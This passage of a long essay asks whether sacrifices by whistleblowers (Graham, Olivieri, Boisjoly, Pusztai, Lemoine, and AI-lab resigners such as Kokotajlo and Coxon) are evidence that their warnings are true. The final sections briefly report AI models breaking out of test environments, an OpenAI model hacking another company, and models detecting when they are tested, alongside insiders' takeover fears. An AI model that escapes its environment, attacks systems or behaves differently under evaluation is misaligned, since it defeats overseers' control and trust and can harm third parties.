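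Graham had reasons for his choices. Bextra was chemically related to Vioxx, and he told the senators that an FDA reviewer had apparently opposed Meridia's approval at first. So the record shows that he knew which drugs were suspicious, but not whether he knew better than his colleagues. He was right about four of the five if we count any drug that now carries a strong warning or restriction, or is no longer sold. That is an easier test, though, because about a third of Downing's 222 medicines had some notable safety problem after approval.

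Graham's account of his record is more flattering. He testified that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs and that only two, Accutane and the arthritis drug Arava, were still on the market, a success rate of 83 percent. But his research and advice had helped to bring about many of the withdrawals, so they are not an independent check on his judgement. His testimony also lists ten drugs that he helped to remove. If those are the other ten, his count is slightly off, because one of them, the bowel drug Lotronex, was back on sale by then, as he mentions later in the testimony.

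These figures don't give his rate of false alarms, because nobody has counted the safe drugs he examined and did not warn about. He doesn't seem to have condemned every drug he saw. At the hearing he said most approved drugs were "remarkably safe" and only a couple each year were really bad.

He also accepted a higher risk of being wrong than his employer did. He complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until somebody had shown with 95 percent certainty that it was not. He compared this to calling a pistol with 100 chambers unloaded because only 90 of them held bullets. His example was Serevent, for which an early British study had found, with "90 percent certainty", more asthma deaths.

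The comparison overstates such evidence. A harmless drug would produce a result at that level by chance about 10 percent of the time, which is different from a 90 percent probability of harm. Suppose 10 of 100 drugs are harmful, and studies flag 8 of those and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 8 of the 17 flagged drugs, or 47 percent, are harmful. Graham's practical point still holds, because most patients would want to know about a 47 percent chance that their asthma inhaler could kill them.

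He risked his career on a single day for everything he said about the five drugs, and there is no reason to think he believed some of it less than the rest. A listener therefore can't use his sincerity to decide which of the warnings to believe. The evidence behind each one was a better guide. For Vioxx and Serevent he could point to large trials, and for Bextra to another scientist's reanalysis of trial data. For Crestor he mentioned a study of muscle injury that he was about to publish, but it covered years before Crestor went on sale. As with the battery engineer, his competence limited how much his sincerity could count as evidence, and his competence varied from drug to drug.

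### Olivieri's two discoveries

Olivieri treated children with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. The regular transfusions that keep patients alive also cause iron to build up in the body, which damages the liver and heart. In the 1990s the standard treatment was deferoxamine, which patients had to infuse under the skin for 10 to 12 hours on most days of the week. Deferiprone, which also removes iron, is taken as a pill.

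Olivieri began as a supporter of the pill. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Investigator's Disclosure Fuels Ethics Debate* recounts that she published promising results in April 1995. That autumn, biopsies showed dangerous levels of iron in some of her patients. Her hospital's ethics board told her to inform them, according to Schafer (2020). But she had signed a contract in 1993 that forbade her to disclose findings without permission from Apotex, which was helping to fund the research.

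Apotex ended both of her trials on May 24, 1996, and threatened legal action if she told patients about the risk, but she told them anyway. Early in 1997 she concluded that the drug might also be scarring patients' livers, and she disclosed that too, despite further legal warnings. By then she knew how the company would respond and chose to accept the consequences.

The dispute lasted for years. Apotex repeatedly took legal action, and in January 1999 the hospital briefly removed her as head of her programme. Gideon Koren, who had run the trials with her, sent anonymous letters attacking her and three colleagues who supported her. He lied about sending them until DNA evidence identified him.

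Miriam Shuchman disputes this version of events in *The Drug Trial*, which The Tyee (2005) describes as a story of rivalry and revenge in a small scientific field. She wrote that Olivieri had cut collaborators out of her research and had sometimes failed to tell Apotex about results. If so, Olivieri may have had personal reasons to keep fighting, but those reasons could not have caused the iron in her patients' livers.

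### What the inquiries decided

Arnold Naimark, whom the hospital had hired to conduct the first inquiry, reported in December 1998 that Olivieri had failed to tell the ethics board promptly about the second risk. She had declined to take part in the inquiry because the hospital had not met her conditions.

The teachers' association (CAUT) set up its own inquiry, which cleared her in *The Olivieri Report* (2001). The association had taken her side, but the inquiry's three members worked unpaid and criticised the association for acting too late. They found that she had no duty to report to the ethics board at that stage, because the trials were over and patients were getting the drug under an emergency programme. Thompson, Baird and Downie say in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2002) that Naimark's group later could not find conclusive evidence of such a duty.

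In December 2001 the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates doctors, dismissed the hospital's complaints against her after consulting a panel of specialists in thalassemia, liver disease, clinical trials and ethics. The hospital had suggested that some of her liver biopsies were unnecessary, but the college called her advice to have them "not only reasonable, but commendable". Three weeks later the university's dean of medicine dismissed similar complaints, writing that he had decided to wait for the college and follow its ruling. His decision is therefore not independent confirmation, although Thompson and his co-authors, who had run the association's inquiry, count it as such.

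The college was judging whether Olivieri had treated her patients properly given what she knew in early 1997, so it did not have to decide whether deferiprone scars the liver. A doctor can be right to warn patients about a danger that later proves unreal, because patients deserve to hear about risks that are far from certain. Suppose doctors should disclose any serious risk they put at one in five or more. If a doctor discloses ten such risks, each with a one-in-five chance of being real, about eight of the warnings will turn out to be false, but the doctor will have been right to give all ten.

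### Is deferiprone safe and effective?

Olivieri's main evidence for scarring appeared in *Long-term safety and effectiveness of iron-chelation therapy with deferiprone for thalassemia major* (1998). Scarring had worsened in 5 of the 14 deferiprone patients whose biopsies she could compare, and in none of 12 patients on deferoxamine. If those five cases had fallen at random among the 26 patients, all five would have been in the deferiprone group about 3 percent of the time. This result was a good reason for concern, but the study was small, and she had not assigned the treatments at random.

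*Lack of progressive hepatic fibrosis during long-term therapy with deferiprone* (2002), a larger study by Ian Wanless and colleagues, found no significant change in liver scarring among 56 patients treated with the drug. Three pathologists examined 112 biopsies taken before and after treatment, without knowing which patient each came from. If scarring had worsened as often as in Olivieri's group, about 20 of the 56 would have got worse. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that Wanless's group suggested Olivieri's result might reflect her small number of patients and the difficulty of grading scars. The study had no comparison group on another drug, but several later studies also failed to find that deferiprone worsened scarring, especially in patients without hepatitis C.

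Olivieri has not changed her mind about deferiprone. Olivieri, Sabouhanian and Gallie (2019), in *Single-center retrospective study of the effectiveness and toxicity*, examined the records of patients at a Toronto hospital. Brenda Gallie was one of the colleagues Koren had attacked in his letters. A liver enzyme that leaks from damaged cells rose in 26 of 40 patients on deferiprone. Ten of them changed treatment and later returned to the original regimen, and the enzyme rose again in all ten. This is strong evidence that the drug caused the rise, but weaker evidence of scarring, because nobody took biopsies. More than half of the treatment periods also involved doses above the recommended maximum. LiverTox, an American government reference work, describes the enzyme rises as infrequent and temporary, and obvious liver injury as rare.

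The two sides also disagree about how well the drug works. In the Toronto records, average liver iron rose from 10 to 18 milligrams per gram on deferiprone alone, but fell from 11 to 6 on deferasirox, a newer pill. These patients were not assigned to their drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Deferiprone has done better in randomised trials. *Randomized controlled trials of iron chelators for the treatment of cardiac siderosis* summarises one in which a scan-based measure of iron in the heart improved by 27 percent on deferiprone and 13 percent on deferoxamine. In a 2020 trial comparing deferiprone with deferasirox in 393 children and teenagers, about 55 percent of those on each drug responded well. Olivieri and her co-authors reply that an independently funded, placebo-controlled trial found no extra benefit to the heart from adding deferiprone to a full dose of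 deferoxamine.

European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999. The FDA refused to approve it as a first-line treatment in 2009, then approved it in 2011 for patients whose other treatment had failed, and in 2021 extended the approval to sickle cell disease. American doctors must check patients' liver enzymes every month, according to PrescriberPoint's *Ferriprox (deferiprone)*. Health Canada judged the balance of benefit, harm and uncertainty positive when it approved a new version of the pill, according to its *Regulatory Decision Summary for Ferriprox, Ferriprox MR* (2023).

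On the present evidence, Olivieri was right that the drug can affect the liver and that it leaves some patients with too much iron, but she was probably wrong that it commonly causes scarring. Her defenders have sometimes treated the evidence for the first two claims as if it also supported the third. CAUT's *Book Portrays Olivieri as More Villain than Victim* was more careful, noting that two of the world's leading blood researchers thought her science was right but conceding that nobody would know for years. Their opinion was better evidence about the drug than her personal losses were, because they could judge the biopsies.

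### Thakur and the falsified records

Thakur's claims were much easier to check. He was a director at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, and had found that the company was inventing test results for medicines it sold around the world. He said he told the company first and went to the authorities when it failed to fix the problems. He resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA under an assumed name. In 2007 he sued under the False Claims Act.

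An official who gets an email from a stranger can't see what the writer has given up, but inspectors could visit Ranbaxy's factories and compare the data the company had submitted with its original laboratory records. In 2008 the FDA barred about 30 of the company's drugs from the United States, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data, Business Standard reported. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, which International Business Times lists as three counts of selling adulterated drugs and four of lying to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

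Thakur received $48.6 million, far more than he could have lost in salary, but only after eight years. By then Ranbaxy had admitted the central charge, so his motives hardly mattered in judging whether his warning was true.

The guilty plea confirmed what Thakur had said about the records, but not that the drugs had hurt anyone. Under American law, a drug can count as adulterated because the factory broke manufacturing rules, even if the pills are sound. In 2009, when the FDA accused Ranbaxy of falsifying data, it said it had not identified any health risk from the company's drugs then on sale. Such a risk would have been hard to find. A patient whose blood pressure pill is too weak may have a stroke that looks like any other, and Ranbaxy had made up the test results that might have revealed the problem.

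## When engineers and scientists paid for a warning, were they right?

Engineers' warnings are sometimes easier to judge than warnings about medicines, because the outcome can be as clear as whether a space shuttle returns safely. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the shuttle Challenger, and it broke apart the next morning. Three nuclear engineers who left General Electric in 1976 were right about some faults but wrong about the threat to life on Earth. Árpád Pusztai said that genetically modified potatoes had harmed his rats, and Blake Lemoine said that a Google chatbot was sentient. Because these four cases ended so differently, they help to show what a listener could have noticed beforehand.

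### What Boisjoly knew about the cold

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber-like O-rings, the second a backup for the first. In January 1985, after an unusually cold spell in Florida, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. The engineers calculated that those rings had been at 53°F. Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, suspected that the cold had made them too stiff to fill the gap in time. He compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

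His colleague Arnold Thompson tested the idea by squeezing a ring between two plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. That July, Boisjoly told his managers in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reprints, that they risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

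Other results were more reassuring. The rings had held in four ground test firings at 47 to 50°F. In October 1985, gas had leaked past a ring at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the whole problem.

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to fly below 53°F. The forecast for the next morning's launch was 26 to 29°F. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that somebody asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't. When somebody else brought up the October flight, he replied that the January leak had been much worse than October's, but he was comparing only two flights. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they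 approved the launch.

The flight records supported a better argument. That night the managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread between 53 and 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

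Edward Tufte, an authority on displaying data, blamed the engineers for not drawing that chart. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, answer that the engineers had tried to get the earlier temperatures and failed. Boisjoly had a stake in this defence, but it seems fair. The engineers reasoned sensibly from the evidence they had, but it supported only a weak case.

Even the full chart would have shown no flights below 53°F, because earlier shuttles had flown at between 53 and 81°F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls going from those temperatures to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". Statisticians who fitted a curve to the record after the accident put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13 percent or more, compared with 2 percent or more at 60°F. If it was 13 percent, Challenger would have returned safely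 about seven times in eight. Boisjoly would then have seemed to have raised a false alarm, although his advice would have been just as good.

To justify a delay, he only needed to show that a cold launch was riskier than a warm one. But Lund testified that the engineers ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, when NASA normally made them prove that it would work.

### What Boisjoly lost, and when

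Boisjoly had made no sacrifices by the night of the telephone call, so nobody on the line could have used them to judge his warning. He had annoyed some managers, but he accepted their right to overrule him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's manager at the launch site, took a more visible risk. He refused to sign the recommendation to launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012).

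Boisjoly's losses came from his testimony after the disaster, according to his account in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. Thiokol's lawyers advised him to answer investigators with only yes or no, but he ignored them and handed over his memos. From mid-March 1986 the company kept him away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint, and in May an executive scolded him for airing the company's dirty laundry. He went on sick leave in July and later on disability pay, at 60 percent of his salary. In *Accountability*, Boisjoly says he sued Thiokol for a billion dollars and NASA for ten million. KERA News reports that the suits failed. He later started a forensic engineering business and gave more than 300 lectures, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*.

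Boisjoly chose part of this sacrifice, since he kept correcting his managers after he saw how much they resented it. In *Closing Remarks*, he writes that he would testify again even if he knew the consequences. That is good evidence that he was sincere about what had happened at Thiokol, but his memos had already confirmed much of his account. He made this sacrifice after the launch, so it is wrong to remember him as having given up his career to stop it.

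### The engineers who left General Electric

Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, three managers in GE's nuclear division in California, gave up their salaries when they spoke out. They resigned in February 1976 to campaign for a state ballot measure that would have restricted new reactors. TIME reported that nobody doubted their sincerity. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that they were due to testify to Congress later that month beside an engineer who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

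Their most specific claim concerned the Mark I containment, the structure around many GE reactors meant to hold in radioactive steam if a pipe bursts. It is small because it forces the steam into a ring-shaped pool of water, which condenses it. Bridenbaugh, who managed a review of the design, had learned in 1975 that its designers had not allowed for the violent forces produced when steam and air rush into the pool. He wanted the plants to shut down until their owners had checked them.

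| What the engineers claimed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Mark I containment may not withstand the forces in its pool | Right about the omission: the regulator required new analysis, and owners strengthened their plants |
| Safety systems are inadequate, as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed | Right: the regulator issued much stricter fire rules in 1980 |
| Defects in design, construction and operation make an accident "a certain event" | Three Mile Island followed in 1979, though a forecast with no date could hardly fail |
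| Reactors and nuclear weapons are "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet" | Wrong about reactors, on the record so far |

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Bad design and human error both contributed, as the three engineers would have expected. But the reactor was another company's model, and its containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material. People living nearby received less radiation on average than a chest X-ray gives.

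The Fukushima disaster of 2011 supports a general distrust of the Mark I containment better than it supports Bridenbaugh's particular complaint, though many people saw it as proof that he had been right. A tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Japanese plant, and three reactors with Mark I containments melted down and leaked. Bridenbaugh had warned about the first moments after a pipe bursts, but these containments failed after long periods without adequate cooling. He told ABC News that he thought the plant had since dealt with the flaws that made him resign. A larger containment would have taken longer to reach a dangerous pressure, so the disaster is still evidence against the design.

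The broad claim did much worse. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total. Our World in Data, a research group that compiles such statistics, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, against about 25 for coal. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but not by enough to close that gap. A country that had taken the engineers' advice and burned coal instead would probably have lost many more lives. (Their worry about weapons is harder to score. All three were upset by plans to sell reactors abroad and by India's nuclear test.)

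As with Graham's five drugs, the same sacrifice accompanied claims of very different quality, and some of the difference was visible in 1976. All three men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. So for the claim about life on Earth, their three resignations were closer to one piece of evidence than three. The Mark I claim came from Bridenbaugh's own work, and other engineers could check it. Congress was asking about unresolved items too, in the first question that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony Before the Joint Committee* (1976) addresses.

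### Pusztai's potatoes

Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, was testing potatoes with an added snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants from insects. He had fed that lectin to rats for six years and found no apparent harm. In the new experiments, some rats ate the modified potatoes, others ordinary potatoes, and others ordinary potatoes mixed with the lectin. If only the rats eating modified potatoes suffered, the cause had to be something other than the lectin, perhaps the process of inserting the gene.

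In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai appeared for 150 seconds on the British television programme *World in Action*. He said his experiments had made him concerned, and that it was "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea-pigs". His institute praised him at first, but two days after the broadcast it suspended him, took his data and forbade him to discuss the work. Pusztai (1999), in *Memorandum submitted by Dr Arpad Janos Pusztai* and in his evidence to the parliamentary committee that received it, said that he had never expected this. Because he did not knowingly accept the punishment, it is weak evidence of his sincerity, which there was little reason to doubt anyway. Moore (1999) reported that he was also feted by the British Medical Association and the Prince of Wales.

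The experiments had problems. The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) drew on six anonymous reviewers. They noted that the modified potatoes contained almost 20 percent less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats in the long trial needed a supplement that might itself have affected them. The people measuring the organs apparently knew what each rat had eaten. Each group had only six rats, according to Stanley Ewen, the pathologist who worked with Pusztai.

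Pusztai told the committee that chance alone would have produced about six statistically significant differences, and he had found 50. That comparison treats every measurement as a separate piece of evidence. But as the Royal Society pointed out, underfeeding a rat affects many of its organs at once, so one poor diet could have produced dozens of differences. Pusztai had sent the committee an analysis by an independent statistician, who found "no consistent pattern of changes in organ weights" across four experiments. COT (1999), the British government's committee on toxicity, also decided that the studies could not by themselves establish what the potatoes did to rats.

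In October 1999 the medical journal *The Lancet* published part of the work. In *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin*, Ewen and Pusztai (1999) claimed less than Pusztai had on television. They attributed the growth of the stomach lining mainly to the lectin gene, and said that other parts of the inserted DNA, or the process of inserting it, "could also have contributed" to changes further down the gut. Fedoroff's *Mendel in the Kitchen* (2004) reports that five of the six reviewers had favoured publication. According to IATP, the editor said that publication was "not a vindication" of the earlier claims. The Royal Society's president replied that no rats had eaten an unmodified diet with equally little protein, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. Without that group, nobody could tell whether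 the gene or the shortage of protein was responsible.

No company ever sold the potatoes. In 2007 Morten Poulsen and colleagues fed rats for 90 days on rice containing the same snowdrop gene. They saw some differences but could not reach a conclusion about safety because, unlike Pusztai, they had no group eating the ordinary food with the lectin added. The evidence on modified foods in general is much better. Chelsea Snell and colleagues reviewed 24 long-term and multigenerational feeding studies in 2012 and found no sign of a health hazard. In 2016 the American National Academies found no good evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones. These studies mostly concern other crops, so they can't explain what happened to Pusztai's rats, but they make a general danger very unlikely.

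His complaint about testing was better founded. He said he knew of only one published, peer-reviewed feeding study when companies were already selling modified food, and the Royal Society agreed that researchers should publish future safety tests.

### Lemoine and the chatbot

Lemoine was a Google engineer who tested LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, for prejudiced language. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. His main evidence was a set of conversations in which LaMDA had generated sentences about being aware of its existence, feeling lonely and fearing being switched off, which would be "exactly like death". Google investigated the claim and rejected it. In June it put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality. He wrote publicly that he might soon lose his job, then published the conversations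 anyway, and Google dismissed him in July. He chose his sacrifice, as did the AI researchers who have resigned over the technology's dangers, and he seems to have been entirely sincere.

Most specialists thought Lemoine's evidence did not show that LaMDA was sentient. A program like LaMDA learns from an enormous amount of human writing which words are likely to come next. People often write about loneliness and the fear of death, and novelists have written a lot of dialogue for frightened machines. A program trained on this writing would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also invited such answers. In one exchange he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true.

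A reader could have seen the problem at the time. The transcript included a line about the happiness of spending time with friends and family, though LaMDA had no family. A year earlier, Google had publicly demonstrated the same program answering questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. If Lemoine would have been equally convinced by a program that felt nothing, then *a* and *b* in the earlier formula are equal, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1, and no sacrifice could have made his belief informative.

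Whether any AI system could be conscious is a separate, open question. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and some philosophers, such as David Chalmers, take the possibility seriously for future systems. Nobody has proved that LaMDA felt nothing. But Lemoine's argument would have been just as weak if LaMDA had felt something, because his evidence would have looked the same either way.

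### What a listener could have noticed

Of these people, the GE engineers had knowingly given up the most when they first spoke, and Boisjoly had given up the least or close to it. Ranking them by sacrifice would not have helped a listener judge their warnings, since Boisjoly's was the best and the GE engineers made both good claims and bad ones.

Credentials would have been a slightly better guide than sacrifice to which warnings were right. Lemoine had no special expertise in consciousness, while Boisjoly and Bridenbaugh warned about parts they worked on. But Pusztai had studied lectins for years and designed the experiments himself, and he still drew stronger conclusions from the experiments than the results supported.

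It would have been more useful to ask how the evidence would have looked if the warning were false. If cold did not affect the O-rings, Thompson's rings should have sprung back about as fast at 50°F as at 100°F, and they didn't. If the modified potatoes were merely low in protein, the rats might well have looked much as they did. LaMDA's sentences would have been the same whether or not the warning was true. This test is easier to apply to a narrow claim, which is partly why the narrow claims did better. Boisjoly's warning was about one joint in cold weather, while Pusztai tested two lines of potato and went on to warn about the nation's food.

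It also helps to know what colleagues with the same data thought. Boisjoly testified that no engineer at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, before or after the managers conferred, so he was not alone in his concern. At Google, the people who examined Lemoine's claim rejected it. Opinion on Pusztai's work was divided. The Rowett's own auditors found no support for his conclusions, as Times Higher Education reported, but Ewen stood by the work and 24 scientists signed a memorandum on Pusztai's behalf. Who picks the reviewers also matters, since Google and the Rowett both had reputations to protect.

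These signs are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and they might be less reliable for new warnings. But a listener could have checked some of them without being an engineer. In 1976, for example, a reporter could have asked GE whether the Mark I's designers had calculated the forces in the pool, which they had not.

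## What have AI insiders given up, and what does it show?

The gravest warning from AI insiders is that the technology may escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. Nobody can test that warning yet, as later trials tested Graham's warnings about medicines. But the same insiders usually also make claims about what people inside the companies believe and how the companies behave, which listeners can check now. A resignation may be strong evidence for one of these three claims and almost no evidence for another.

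### The equity Kokotajlo expected to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo joined the governance division of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he had stopped trusting its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who saw the document, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

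Kokotajlo refused. He estimated that his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, if not more, and it was later reported to be worth about $2 million. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with around $350,000.

Kokotajlo has confirmed that he kept his equity. Vox published the terms that May, and Getahun reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never used the clause and that he had been unaware of it. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity for refusing to sign. But Kokotajlo thought the money was gone when he made his decision, so the decision is as good a sign of sincerity as if he had lost it.

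Someone who didn't share his worries would have had an excellent reason to sign. The gains he could foresee from refusing were small. People who worry about AI risk admired him for it, and one of them talked of raising money to replace part of the equity. He has since become well known and runs a nonprofit, but as a governance researcher in April 2024 he could hardly have counted on that.

He gave up the money to stay free to criticise OpenAI, rather than to make a particular criticism. As with Harris's confession in *Williamson*, a listener should ask which of his statements the sacrifice supports. It is good evidence that he thought the company was behaving badly enough that he would want to say so, but not evidence about when AGI will arrive. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could share his judgement with the public more easily than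 he could share documents.

### How Kokotajlo's forecasts have done

Kokotajlo's forecasts are a better guide to his competence than his sacrifice is. In August 2021 he published an essay describing how AI would develop, year by year, up to 2026. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote in 2025 that several of its predictions had proved prescient. Kokotajlo's organisation credits him with foreseeing training runs that cost $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He was too cautious in places. He expected AI to reach expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. He wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, so inside access can't explain its successes.

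In April 2025 Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents surpass people at everything around the end of 2027. That date is still a year away, but in early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Where it could measure progress with numbers, AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the end-of-2027 milestone would arrive around the middle of 2029. Kokotajlo had already said in November 2025 that his median estimate for AGI had moved into the 2030s.

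That grade doesn't cover 2026, when OpenAI's models produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hacked another company. The AI newsletter Interconnects credits these events with getting the public's attention. A grade for 2026 might well be more favorable to him.

This record suggests he is good at forecasting what AI will be able to do, although in 2025 he expected it somewhat too soon. But none of the graded forecasts tests the claim people most want to judge, that capable AI will turn on its makers, and skill at predicting what AI can do is little evidence about that.

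### Cheaper departures

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several people who issued warnings when they left AI companies. They differ in what they risked, what they were in a position to see and what they claimed.

| Who left, and when | What leaving put at risk | What the speaker was placed to see | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Probably little, as he was 75 and had a long career behind him | Decades of research in the field | The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 to 20 percent |
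| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Equity of about $2 million, which he kept | Governance work | The leaders can't be trusted with AGI |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Unclear; a rival hired him the same month | The safety team he helped to lead | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Unclear | The safeguards research team he led | The world is in peril, from AI and much else |
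| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A first grant of shares, and a career in the industry | How two companies train their models | Both companies are "gambling with our lives" |

Leike may have given up almost nothing overall, since Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, gave him a similar job. Anthropic would also benefit from criticism of OpenAI. Yet his claim was the easiest of the five to check, because it concerned how OpenAI had treated his own team. Fortune reported that month, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised.

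Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said he left so that he could speak freely. He had no obvious reason to lie, so a bigger sacrifice would have added little to his credibility. His estimate is doubtful because nobody has a reliable method for making one. Sharma's letter is harder to use as evidence. He wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, but a listener can't check that without knowing which pressures he meant.

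### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

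Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he left two months before that point. Nobody has published the value of his grant. The closest comparison is Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). Six months at the same rate would come to about $525,000, but this is a guess based on one person at another company, and Coxon's first grant could easily have been worth half or twice as much. He also gave up his salary and all the shares he would have received later.

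Reports conflict on how long Coxon spent at Anthropic. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says three years, but the article says three years at both companies combined. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a news report that he started in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. Coxon himself says four months, which would mean he started around May. He is probably right, because he knows when he started and four months fits his statement that his shares were two months away. If he did start in July, the shares were about four months away, and waiting for them would have been a little harder. Whichever start date is right, most of his inside knowledge is of OpenAI.

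He kept his OpenAI equity, the size of which is also unknown. If it is large, the loss at Anthropic hurt him less than it would have hurt someone with no savings. But he also attacked OpenAI and suggested a possible temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to raise the value of its shares.

The timing of Coxon's decision is the most informative part of it. A person who wanted only attention could have waited until November, collected the shares and then posted the same words. But a fame-seeker might not have wanted to miss the moment, since AI models had been breaking out of their test environments all summer. Coxon told Wired that timing explained the reaction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out that he had a Wikipedia article within a day and more career options than a week earlier. He has mentioned commentary and auditing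 AI companies as possible next jobs.

Those gains weaken the evidence of his sincerity only to the extent that he foresaw them. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and none had caused anything like this reaction. On September 7, he could reasonably have expected a few days of press coverage. On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote.

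### What he had and hadn't seen

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. This makes him a more credible witness, because someone inventing a scandal would have alleged actual misconduct. His warning also differs in kind from Wigand's and Bowen's. Coxon reported no broken rule and leaked no document, whereas Bowen had counted defective mortgages.

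He did report some things from experience. He said models often detect when somebody is testing them, and that this was now "just a daily fact" of the work. Both companies have published similar findings, so a listener needn't rely on him for that. He also said executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more openly in private.

The rest was a forecast. He told CBS News that AI is safe for people to use today and that the danger lies in more powerful systems (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow smart enough to kill*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate to the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". The deadline makes this a better forecast than the General Electric engineers' "certain event", which had none. But "could" removes much of that advantage, because if things are not out of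 control by the end of 2027, he can truthfully say that he only thought it possible.

### Critics and colleagues

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, made the most careful criticism. He accepts that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views. He takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously, but considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

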